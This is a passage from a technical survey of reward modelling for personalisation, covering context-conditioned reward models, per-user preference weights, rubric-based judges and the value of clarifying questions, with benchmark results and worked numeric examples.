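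The dataset's construction limits it in other ways. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria first and then replies to fit them, so a model could often succeed by matching words, such as by pairing the criterion about economic impact with a reply containing "from an economic perspective". The contexts are short, true and relevant, whereas a real user's file would also contain much irrelevant information. Pitis and colleagues did the human check themselves, on 100 comparisons for each type of context. Their high agreement shows that the labels make sense, but no user with a stake in the answer chose between the replies. And because the preferred reply in every pair changes with the context by design, the data can't show how often this happens with real requests.

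### Reward models of 2025 and 2026

Since then, researchers have built reward models that take the standard of judgement as an input. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the task as learning a score $S(P, Q, X)$ for reply $X$ to request $Q$ under a principle $P$. The principle can be any instruction in plain language, including several criteria in order of priority, and the model should also work with principles that were not in its training data.

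Most reward models have no separate input for a principle, but a user can put the same information in the request. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how well 24 set-ups of reward models and language-model judges use this information. Their benchmark has 1,097 items, drawn from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four replies to the same basic request, written by language models in four different styles. Each style is defined by settings from 1 to 5 for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two styles differ by at least 8 points, summed across the five scales.

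A language model then wrote a new version of the request for each reply, so that only that reply would suit it. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", for example, a request for a precise legal definition goes with a short, very formal reply, and a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers goes with a long, casual one. Every request also has two paraphrases, which makes twelve requests per item. Zhou and Li used other language models to check the items, tested the mathematics and code for correctness, and inspected a fifth of the items by hand.

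Each reply is the right answer to one of the four requests, so a ranker that always put the replies in the same order would get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best of four exactly 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had the best pairwise score, 69.97%, and picked the best of four 49.16% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger chat model that ranked all four replies at once, scored about the same, with 69.77% and 49.27%. Two models trained on preferences without a separate reward model scored only about 55% on pairs.

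Rephrasing the request also often changed the ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2 gave the same full ranking for all three wordings in 58% of cases, and Qwen3-235B in only 16%. This is a strict test, because swapping the two worst of the four replies counts as a change. Still, a context-conditioned ranker is of limited use if its ranking depends on how the user words the context.

So general-purpose reward models respond to a stated preference, but not reliably. The untrained model in the 2024 experiments scored 74.9% on scenarios. That test is too different from *RMGAP* for a direct comparison, but the *RMGAP* results give no sign that the problem went away by itself. They also don't show that it is hard to fix, because the 24 set-ups include the reward model that Pitis and colleagues started from but not the version they trained on reversals, which is the one most likely to do well. The benchmark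 covers only style, in English, and all its text is synthetic. Some items may have more than one defensible answer, so even a perfect ranker might score below 100%.

The strongest chat models of 2026 have also had difficulty with a similar task. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested assistants rather than reward models, though such assistants can also act as raters. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the user's stored preference, the request and four candidate replies the same but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market stall. Their wristband has either plenty of credit or just enough for coffee from the self-service urn.

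Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight models, choosing appropriately in both situations in 66.4% of pairs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 57.9% and Grok 4.6, which came last, in 23.6%. Picking replies at random would succeed in 12.5%. When Lu and colleagues removed the situation from the input, the models they retested chose the preference-based reply about equally often whether or not the preference applied, so the models had been using the situation when they had it. A stricter instruction to check whether the preference applied cut Claude Opus 5's misuse of it from 11.5% to 3.6% of cases, but also made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference where it did apply.

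Choosing a reply was also easier for the models than writing one. When the models wrote their own answers, Lu and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each answer suited its situation. Both answers did in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both versions of the coffee example, but when it wrote its own answer for the user with little credit, it advised them to skip the urn and go to another shop.

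The context can also be a user's past choices. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, gave such choices to reward models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, then swapped the chosen and rejected labels so that the history described someone with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Yet adding the histories had raised accuracy on one training set from 48% to 97%, so the models were using the added text. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked, instead of which replies the user had preferred. These models are very small, and larger ones may do better. But a gain in accuracy from adding context doesn't prove that a model uses the context as intended. Reversing the preferences in the context and checking whether the ranking of the replies also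 reverses is a better test.

### Whether context changes what people want

A defender of one shared model can also argue that when preferences seem to reverse, the underlying preference stays the same and context changes how important each feature is. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) makes this case for robots. Someone may want a kitchen robot to keep away from the stove when the stove is hot, but not care when it is off. This person wants safety in both situations, but distance to the stove affects safety only when the stove is hot.

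Their method gives each feature $\phi_k$ of a state $s$, such as the distance to the stove, a "calibrated" version $\phi'_k$ that also depends on the rest of the state. When the stove is off, for example, every distance should get the same value. In the simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum,

$$R(s) = \sum_k \theta_k\, \phi'_k\big(\phi_k(s), s\big),$$

where the weights $\theta_k$ represent the person's lasting priorities. To learn $\phi'_k$, the method shows people two states and asks in which one the robot better respects that particular feature.

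The same idea can explain the heart scan example. For illustration, suppose each reply has a score from 0 to 1 for plain wording and another for clinical detail. The clinical reply, A, scores 0.2 and 0.9, and the everyday reply, B, scores 0.9 and 0.3. If the weights for a patient are 1 for plain wording and 0.2 for clinical detail, A totals 0.38 and B totals 0.96. If the weights for a cardiologist are 0.1 and 1, A totals 0.92 and B totals 0.39. The order reverses, although both users want to understand the scan. A single reward model could learn this common aim from everyone's data, and would need the context only to set the weights.

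In simulations with a robot arm, the method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. Its lead was smaller when context affected all three features of a task instead of one. However, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues built the simulated people on the assumption that context changes only how much each feature matters. The simulations therefore show that the method is efficient if that assumption holds, but they can't test whether it holds for real people.

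Some reversals seem to require more than a change in how important each feature is. If A is at least as good as B on every feature, no change in importance can put B first unless a feature starts to count against a reply, as it must for the user who is collecting bad examples. The ranker still has to learn what suits each purpose, even if we say that this user, like everybody else, wants a reply that suits the purpose. Any two people share a preference when it is described that generally.

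The 12-person user study is also mixed evidence for a shared model. Each participant answered 100 questions about how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a human, and another 100 about the effect of a stove's heat. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their wishes than the uncalibrated ones, with little further gain after 50 questions. But they did not all agree on what the context should change. Six had broadly the same view about sharp utensils, and the other six described five variations on it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each had their own version.

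The proportions are rough because they come from so few people and only two features. They suggest that people have a common pattern that a shared model could learn, but also differ in ways that a description of the situation doesn't explain. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that a system might start from the common pattern, but they consider it crucial to adjust it to each person. A context-conditioned reward model can do this only if its input includes something about the person as well as the situation.

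## Working out the context when nobody has stated it

A context-conditioned reward model needs a description of the context, and users rarely write one. Developers have tried two ways to make up for this without asking users. One is to use earlier choices by a person, or by people like them, to estimate what that person wants. The other is to have a language model list what a good reply to the request would need, and then score the replies against the list.

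### Fitting a few weights to each person

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, divide the reward model into a large part that everyone shares and a very small part for each person. The score of reply $y$ for person $h$ is

$$r_h(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\, \phi_k(x, y),$$

where the features $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone and the weights $w_{h,k}$ belong to one person. The heart scan example used the same kind of sum, but there the features had names. Here training finds them. Each comparison carries an anonymous number for its rater, and training adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights change. Fitting them is ordinary logistic regression, which needs few examples.

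Suppose, for illustration, that there are two features, plain wording and clinical detail, and that a cardiologist has made three earlier choices. The replies she chose differed from the ones she rejected by (−0.5, 0.6), (−0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.5), which adds up to (−0.6, 1.5). Starting from weights of zero, one step of logistic regression moves the weights in the direction of this sum, and with a step size of 2 they become exactly (−0.6, 1.5). In the heart scan case, the clinical reply A differs from the everyday reply B by (−0.7, 0.6). Its lead for this user is therefore

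$$(-0.6)(-0.7) + (1.5)(0.6) = 1.32,$$

and the model predicts that she will choose A with probability $\sigma(1.32) \approx 0.79$. Nobody told the model her profession. A full fit would repeat the step many times, with some limit on the size of the weights, since three choices that all fit the same pattern would otherwise push them up forever.

Barreto and colleagues also work out how many raters such a model needs. Suppose that $m$ raters make $n$ choices each. For any fixed model, the gap between its loss on these data and its loss on the whole population is, with high probability, at most about

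$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

apart from a term that shrinks faster as $m$ grows. Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from one choice to another by the same person, $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies between people, and $g$ depends only on how certain the bound has to be. More choices from the same raters reduce only the first term. By this measure the 40 or so contractors who trained InstructGPT were few, however many comparisons each of them made. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater. Nobody could follow that advice to the letter, because one choice says very little about a person's weights.

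In the main experiment, the raters were synthetic. Each one liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and always chose the reply that scored higher across all 13. Barreto and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on about 61,000 comparisons and tested it on 500 new raters. After seeing ten of a rater's choices, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which were given the same ten choices as text, did no better than chance.

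Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without records of which rater made each choice, and refitted its last layer to each new user. The refitted model did no better than the original. Training on pooled choices had apparently produced features on which people agree, so reweighting them could capture little of how users differ. If this holds more widely, developers can't train a general reward model first and personalise it later by refitting the last layer. They would need to record who made each choice from the start.

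The synthetic users suit the method because their preferences really are weighted sums of fixed features. In a harder test, existing reward models trained on human preferences stood in for users, and the method matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases after 50 choices. But Barreto and colleagues had kept only the examples on which at least three of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority. The test therefore shows a gain where people disagree, but it doesn't measure how often they disagree.

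### Describing the person in words

Weights are hard for a user to read or correct. Pitis and colleagues tried inferring a written profile instead. They made up five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label their reversal data as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then saw between 2 and 32 of a user's choices and wrote a new profile from them, without seeing the original. The 7-billion-parameter reward model they had trained on reversals then used the inferred profile to predict the user's other choices. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on average and for two of the users.

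| | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 choices | From 32 choices | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five users | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| User 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| User 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |

On average, two choices give 40% of the benefit of the true profile, and 32 choices give 85%. User 3 gains most, because this user's tastes conflict with the model's defaults and the model is wrong about two times in three without a profile. A general ranker serves such users worst, and a handful of choices is enough to prevent the worst of the errors. Even the true profile helps user 5 much less.

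The experiment is easier than the real task. GPT-4 Turbo produced the labels from a written profile and then inferred a written profile from the labels, so a short description of the choices in the model's own vocabulary was sure to exist. A real person's choices may have no such summary. The last column also shows how much a profile leaves undecided. The reward model scored about 80% with a complete description of the person, but the same model had scored 96.2% with a description of the situation behind each request.

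### Borrowing the preferences of a community

New users have no history, so recommender systems often rely on data from similar people. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) do the same with Reddit communities in *COMPO*. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 communities on politics, gender, finance, history and science. In each pair, one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other despite appearing later, so it hadn't won by being visible for longer. They put the community's name in front of the question, and the model has to learn from the votes what that community likes.

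Adding the community's name improved reward models only slightly. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 66.2% on science and from 63.3% to 64.5% on gender, with the other three subjects in between. One likely reason is that the community can often be inferred from the question. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, and found that adding the name helped the trained chat model less when the classifier was more confident. The data may also limit the effect, because each pair comes from a single thread in one community, so the dataset can rarely show two communities ranking the same two replies differently.

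The community's name mattered more for policies, which Kumar and colleagues trained directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as judge, replies from the policy given the name beat those from a policy without it in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the subject. When the policy was given a random community's name instead, its replies won only 41% to 48% of the time against those written with the right name. Human raters preferred the replies written with the community's name by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, which fits the earlier result that averaging does the most harm to people far from the default. But these raters were guessing which reply a community would upvote, and 42% of them were new to that community.

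A community's votes are also an average, so a member who disagrees with most of the others is in the same position as a minority user under a general ranker, only in a smaller population. Kumar and colleagues also warn that serving each community what it already upvotes could reinforce echo chambers.

### Whether comparisons are enough

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make a much stronger objection to learning from past choices. They consider a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, that reads a new person's comparisons and adapts its scores on the spot. They claim that this adaptation is "fundamentally impossible" from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

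Their proof starts from the same weighted sum of features as before. Let $d_i$ be the difference in features between the two replies in pair $i$, let $z_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which reply the person chose, and let $\theta$ be the person's true weights. The simplified one-layer transformer in the proof predicts the choice for a new pair with difference $d_q$ as

$$\sigma\big(\hat\mu^\top U d_q\big), \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i d_i \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh\big(\tfrac12 d^\top\theta\big)\, d\big],$$

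where training fixes the matrix $U$ and the arrow shows what $\hat\mu$ approaches as the number of choices grows. To be right about everybody, multiplying by $U$ would have to turn $\hat\mu$ back into $\theta$. But $\hat\mu$ is a curved function of $\theta$, and multiplication by a fixed matrix can't undo a curve.

For example, suppose there is only one feature, and the two replies in every pair differ by 1 on it. The average of $z_i d_i$ is $\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$ for a person whose weight is 1 and $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ for a person whose weight is 4. Multiplying the averages by 2.16 recovers the first person's weight but gives 2.1 instead of 4 for the second.

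The proof rules out recovering the weights with one fixed linear map. This limits that architecture, but it doesn't support the general claim. Only a weight of 4 gives an average of 0.96, so the comparisons do identify the person. The same is true with many features, as long as the pairs differ in every direction, because different weights always lead to different averages. Logistic regression solves for the weights without assuming a linear relationship, and Barreto and colleagues use it to fit theirs from comparisons alone.

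Sun and colleagues' remedy, recording how long people take to choose, is still interesting. They use a standard psychological model in which evidence for one option builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. Strong preferences therefore lead to quick decisions. If $t$ is the response time, the model implies

$$d^\top\theta = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid d]}{\mathbb{E}[t \mid d]}.$$

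In the example, the average times are 0.231 for the first person and 0.121 for the second, and dividing recovers the weights of 1 and 4. The linear shortcut works because the curve cancels out.

In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 69.4% to 87.5% on a kind of person absent from the training data. On familiar kinds of people, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. In real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, response times raised accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 earlier choices to go on, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with only 4. So response times seem to carry some information about how strongly people feel. It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to chat replies, where the time someone takes depends heavily on how much there is to read. For each pair, the theory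 also averages over several people with identical preferences, but a developer has only one response from one user.

### Changing the model instead of its input

When Wang and colleagues reversed the past choices in the input of their small reward models, only 14% of the correct predictions changed. They conclude that including the choices in the input isn't enough, and that the model itself should change for each user. Test-time training keeps updating a small set of weights while the model is in use.

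Their version takes one layer of the reward model and represents each earlier reply by a vector $k$, the layer's internal activity at the end of that reply. With $k_i^+$ for the chosen reply and $k_i^-$ for the rejected one, the user's weights are

$$W_u = W_0 + \eta\, v \sum_i \big(k_i^+ - k_i^-\big)^\top,$$

where $W_0$ holds the shared weights, $\eta$ sets the size of the change, and $v$ is a learned direction linked to higher reward. A new reply that resembles the chosen ones then gets a higher score, and one that resembles the rejected ones gets a lower score. Swapping all the labels changes the sign of the sum, so for a single layer it exactly reverses the adjustment. This is almost the calculation from the cardiologist example, with the model's internal activity in place of named features. It is also close to the linear shortcut that Sun and colleagues prove inexact, but the size of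 a score can be wrong while the order of the replies is right.

With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of the correct predictions. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on three sets of simulated users with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters. A shared model scored 49.9%, 58.4% and 48.8%, and adding the past choices to the input raised this only to 53.3%, 60.5% and 51.1%. Test-time training reached 75.4%, 64.0% and 61.3%. Fine-tuning a few weights for each user was the next best method on the first and third sets, at 69.6% and 58.2%. Changing the weights seems to matter more than which method is used to change them.

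The evidence doesn't show that putting context in the input generally fails. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, while the model that Pitis and colleagues trained on reversals had 7 billion and made good use of written profiles. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were much larger and still failed to use ten raw choices, but the synthetic users in that test had odd tastes, such as a liking for adverbs, and both models are now at least two generations out of date. A reasonable reading is that raw lists of choices are a poor format for a language model, and that a developer should either summarise them or fit weights to them.

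### Judges that write their own criteria

The methods described so far need a record of somebody's choices. A language model acting as a judge can instead start by working out what the request calls for. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge, built at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The judge reads the request and all the candidate replies, writes principles for judging them, assesses each reply in words, and then scores each from 1 to 10.

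Writing principles does not necessarily help a model judge replies. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o picked the best reply to difficult chat requests 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to the right answer, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. Pitis and colleagues likewise found that criteria written by GPT-4 helped little unless GPT-4 knew the user's choice.

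So Liu and colleagues trained the judge to write better principles. They first trained it on its own attempts, discarding those that picked the wrong reply and all requests on which every attempt succeeded. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge gave the recorded best reply the highest score and −1 otherwise. In use, the judge can score the same replies up to 32 times, writing new principles each time, and add up the scores. A second model, trained from the same 27-billion-parameter base as the judge, can discard attempts that look unreliable.

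The table compares this judge with an ordinary reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base model on compatible data. Each column is a general benchmark for reward models. The two PPE columns test agreement with human preferences and recognition of correct answers.

| | Reward Bench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
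| Judge, one attempt | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Judge, 32 attempts | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Judge, 32 attempts, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The principles help somewhat, since a single attempt scored 69.9 overall with them and 67.5 without. But the ordinary model scored higher on both parts of PPE, even when the judge used 32 filtered attempts. The judge's advantage is more even performance across benchmarks, though it needs much more compute per judgement.

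Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used written criteria to train a policy. For each request, a language model writes a rubric, a checklist of 7 to 20 items with weights. If $c_j$ is 1 when the reply meets item $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall has a weight of 0.9. An alternative version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, worked better.

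Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The policy scored 23.9% when trained on scores from a judge with no rubric, and 32.0% when trained with rubrics that a language model had written from the request alone. When that model was also given a reference answer, the policy scored 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% it scored with rubrics written by people. In the main experiments, one fixed list of general criteria for all requests did worse than separate rubrics because it didn't cover each request's specific needs.

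These gains are larger than those from principles in the DeepSeek experiments, but the test favours the method because HealthBench scores replies with rubrics and the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and the main evaluations. Some of the improvement may come from learning how that judge applies a checklist. However, the policies also improved by up to 7% in relative terms on a multiple-choice science test, which learning to satisfy checklists can't easily explain.

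Work in 2026 has mostly extended this approach to new sources of criteria and new kinds of task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes QuRL, a method that collects criteria for each open-ended question from the web and uses them as rewards. The survey also reports that training with both rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for questions with a definite answer works better than training with either alone. It adds that rubrics can penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that reaches the right answer. The criteria in these methods describe the subject of the question more fully but add nothing about the person asking it.

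### Where the criteria come from

A judge like DeepSeek's is a single general reward model in the sense that it uses one set of parameters for everyone. It resembles a context-conditioned model in that it scores replies against a text $z$ that differs from request to request, but it generates $z$ from the request and the replies alone. Two users who send the same words therefore get the same criteria, apart from random variation unrelated to who they are. On average the judge gives everyone the same ranking, so the argument that one ranking can't serve users who need opposite orders fully applies to it.

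When the request doesn't state the context, the criteria depend on what the judge learned to assume. DeepSeek rewarded its judge for agreeing with the choices recorded in preference data, so the judge learned to write the principles that best explain those choices. If most raters imagined a patient reading the heart scan report, the judge will write that a good reply uses everyday words. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reference answer adds expert knowledge to the criteria, along with any assumption its writer made about who was asking.

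The painkiller example shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose a rubric has three items: the reply gives the standard dose (essential), it tells people with the illness to take less (essential), and it uses plain words (optional). Reply A, which gives only the standard dose in plain words, scores $1.3/2.3 \approx 0.57$, and a reply that adds the warning scores 1. If whoever wrote the rubric didn't think of the illness, Reply A gets full marks. A good judge can therefore give weight to a rare but serious danger, which a count of raters' choices did badly, and can favour a reply that covers both cases.

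Adding up scores from many attempts doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that in eight attempts out of ten the judge assumes a healthy user and gives reply A a 9 and the cautious reply B a 6, and that in the other two it assumes an ill user and gives A a 1 and B a 9. A still wins, by 74 points to 66. Averaging scores over contexts is closer to expected utility than counting votes, but on a scale from 1 to 10, even a reply recommending a fatal dose can score at most nine points below the other reply in each attempt.

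Written criteria have one clear advantage over a bare score because people can read them. A user who sees "assumes the reader is a patient" can correct that assumption. But Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics and DeepSeek's principles stay inside the training process, where the user never sees them.

### A fact about today's request

Past choices and written criteria improve the estimate of how likely each context is, but they cannot determine which context applies when that depends on a fact that is new or specific to the request.

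Suppose that on earlier health questions, people with the illness chose the cautious reply nine times in ten, and everyone else chose it half the time. A user has turned down the cautious reply three times in a row. Before counting these choices, the odds that the user is ill are 1 to 4. Each choice divides the odds by five, so they fall to 1 to 500, a probability of about 0.2%. This is far below the 9% at which the cautious reply becomes better on average, so a personalised ranker puts the standard dose first. For nearly everyone with this history, that is an improvement on the cautious dose. But someone who was diagnosed last week can have the same history, and the personalised ranker would put their probability of illness at 0.2%, while a general one would have left it at 20%.

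The same thing happens, with less at stake, when the cardiologist asks about a scan on behalf of her father and wants something she can read to him. Her record is strong evidence that she wants the clinical reply. A judge that writes its own criteria may do better here by accident, because it ignores her record and assumes a patient is asking, but that assumption would make it wrong the rest of the time.

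How much this matters depends on the kind of context that decides between the replies. A user's taste in length, tone and technical detail changes slowly, and the experiments suggest that a system can learn a good part of it from a few dozen choices. But a diagnosis, a deadline or the person an answer is for can change from one request to the next. If the request doesn't mention such a fact, the system has to get it elsewhere, most directly by asking the user.

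## When the best reply is a question

A chat system that lacks a fact about the user can ask for it, so a ranker may have to score a question as one of the candidate replies. Questions are awkward to score because they give the user nothing by themselves. Their value depends on the user's answer and on what the system does with it.

### What a question is worth

Let $C$ be a question, $c$ the cost of the extra turn to the user, and $y'$ the reply that the policy writes once the user has answered. With $u(z, y)$ again standing for how good a reply is in context $z$, the question is worth

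$$V(C) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(z, y')\big] - c.$$

The policy should ask if $V(C)$ is higher than the average utility of the best reply it could give at once.

In the painkiller example, reply A gives everyone the standard dose and is worth −1.2 on average, while reply B gives everyone the cautious dose and is worth 0. Reply C asks whether the user has the illness, with an assumed penalty of 0.2 for the extra turn. If the policy always uses the answer correctly, every user gets the right dose, which is worth 0.8 on average. Reply C is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and should rank first.

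A policy can also ask a good question and then go wrong, for example by losing track of the answer and reciting the usual advice. Suppose it uses the answer correctly with probability $q$ and otherwise gives the standard dose whatever the user said. Then

$$V(C) = 0.8q - 1.2(1 - q) - 0.2 = 2q - 1.4,$$

and C beats B only when $q$ exceeds 0.7. With a policy that has a $q$ of 0.9, the question is worth 0.4. With a policy that has a $q$ of 0.5, the same words are worth −0.4, and the user would be better off with the cautious dose. The threshold also depends on what kind of mistake the policy makes. If it fell back on the cautious dose instead, C would be worth $0.8q - 0.2$ and would beat B as soon as $q$ exceeded 0.25.

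The right rank of a question therefore depends on the policy that asks it. A reward model that receives only the request and the reply has no access to $q$, and adding a description of the user would not help, because $q$ describes the policy. This matters only when the policies in use fall on different sides of the threshold. Any recent chat model can probably use a yes-or-no answer about an illness, so a fixed score for that question would do little harm. A fixed score is riskier in longer exchanges. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which language models did much worse when information arrived over several turns than when they had it all at the start. It also cites a case in which telling models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse.

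### Why single-turn comparisons undervalue questions

In a single-turn comparison, the rater sees the conversation so far and two candidate replies, but not how the conversation would continue after either one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why chat systems so often guess what a user meant. A complete answer based on a guess looks more helpful than a question, and the rater cannot tell whether the question would have led to a better answer.

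The painkiller example shows how this could happen. Suppose again that users compare the replies themselves and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A user who judges only the next turn values C at −0.2, because C carries a penalty of 0.2 and has not yet produced a dose. A user who has seen the whole conversation, in which the policy uses the answer correctly, values C at 0.8 if they don't have the illness and −0.2 if they do.

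| | Judging the next turn | Judging the finished conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 58% | 58% |
| C beats A | 39% | 56% |
| C beats B | 45% | 64% |

A reward model fitted to the first column ranks the replies A, B, C, the reverse of their order by average utility. One fitted to the second column ranks them C, A, B, which correctly puts the question first but still puts the dangerous dose above the cautious one.

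Letting people see the finished conversation only partly solves the problem. In the second column, C beats A only because users' choices are noisy. If users always chose the reply that turned out better for them, everyone without the illness would choose A, which gives them the same dose without the delay, and C would lose four comparisons in five. Again, a vote to avoid a small annoyance counts as much as a vote to avoid a serious harm.

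### Labels based on the later turn

Zhang and colleagues propose that raters answer each candidate question, read the model's next reply, and compare the candidates by that final answer. The procedure would work with human raters, but the experiments used simulated users and short factual questions that people had typed into Google.

Each question came with a list of answers that annotators had accepted, which could differ because people had understood the question differently. For each answer, Zhang and colleagues created one simulated user who wanted it. When the model asked a clarifying question, a language model that knew the wanted answer replied for the user, and a separately trained model then answered the original question. A candidate's label depended on the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer won, to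 discourage needless questions. Averaging success across users avoids the problem with voting, since a user who gets the right answer a turn later still counts as a success. But it counts all failures equally, so it would not distinguish a dangerous dose from an unhelpful one.

The test set was AmbigQA, with 1,960 questions. Of these, 788 had one accepted answer and 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 accepted answers on average. The score is F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the accepted answers that it finds. The table gives the results for systems built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

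| | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, after supervised training | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, further trained with a single-turn reward model | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, further trained with later-turn labels | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Asks or answers, trained with later-turn labels | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

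The third row shows results for an off-the-shelf reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. Its scores made Llama 3 slightly worse at asking questions but improved a system built on Gemma by 0.7 points and one built on Llama 2 by 2.4. Labels based on the later turn improved all three by 5 to 7 points.

Every training pair for the systems that always ask consisted of two questions, so the experiment suggests only that a single-turn reward model is poor at telling a useful question from a useless one. It does not test whether such a model undervalues questions relative to direct answers. Testing that would have required also training the system in the last row with single-turn scores.

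The scores on clear questions raise a more serious doubt, because the best system gained 11.7 points over direct answering on them, almost as much as the 12.5 points it gained on ambiguous ones. If asking helps by revealing which reading the user had in mind, it should help little when a question has only one reading.

One possible reason is that the simulated users gave hints. GPT-4, which played the user, had the accepted answer, and the filter only caught replies that contained that answer in full. In one example, the user wants to know when a film about a sea of monsters came out. The model asks whether they mean the one released in 2013 or in 2022, and the simulated user picks 2013. The accepted answer is 7 August 2013. In another, the model repeats the user's question by asking which individual or organisation won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, and the reply refers to "the individuals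 who won". The plural suggests more than one winner, and the model then names both winners, whereas the system that answered directly named only one.

Hints from the simulated user can't explain every improvement over direct answering. When the model asked about the third film in another series, the user said only that they meant the release date on all platforms, and the model still got right a date that the direct system had got wrong. The extra turn may help the model recall a fact, or the separately trained answering model may be better. Comparing the systems that always ask with each other is fairer than comparing them with direct answering, because they all used the same simulated user and answering model. But training on later-turn labels rewards any question that leads to the right answer, including one that draws out a hint. Compared with the single-turn reward model, these labels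 added 6.7 points on clear questions and 5.0 on ambiguous ones. If the benefit came from resolving ambiguity, the gain should be larger on the ambiguous questions.

The best system also asks every time, and F1 does not penalize asking. The system that could choose whether to ask did so on 57% of questions and scored 29.1, between the scores for direct answering and always asking. Its decisions matched the human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 54% of the time, compared with 51% for random decisions at the same rate. When Zhang and colleagues merged the asking and answering models into one, F1 fell from 36.5 to 34.6. This small loss illustrates the point about $q$, because a question is worth less when the system that follows it up is weaker.

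### Scoring a reply by the conversation it starts

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea from one later answer to the rest of the conversation. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $m$ the candidate reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ a possible continuation. The score of the reply is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big],$$

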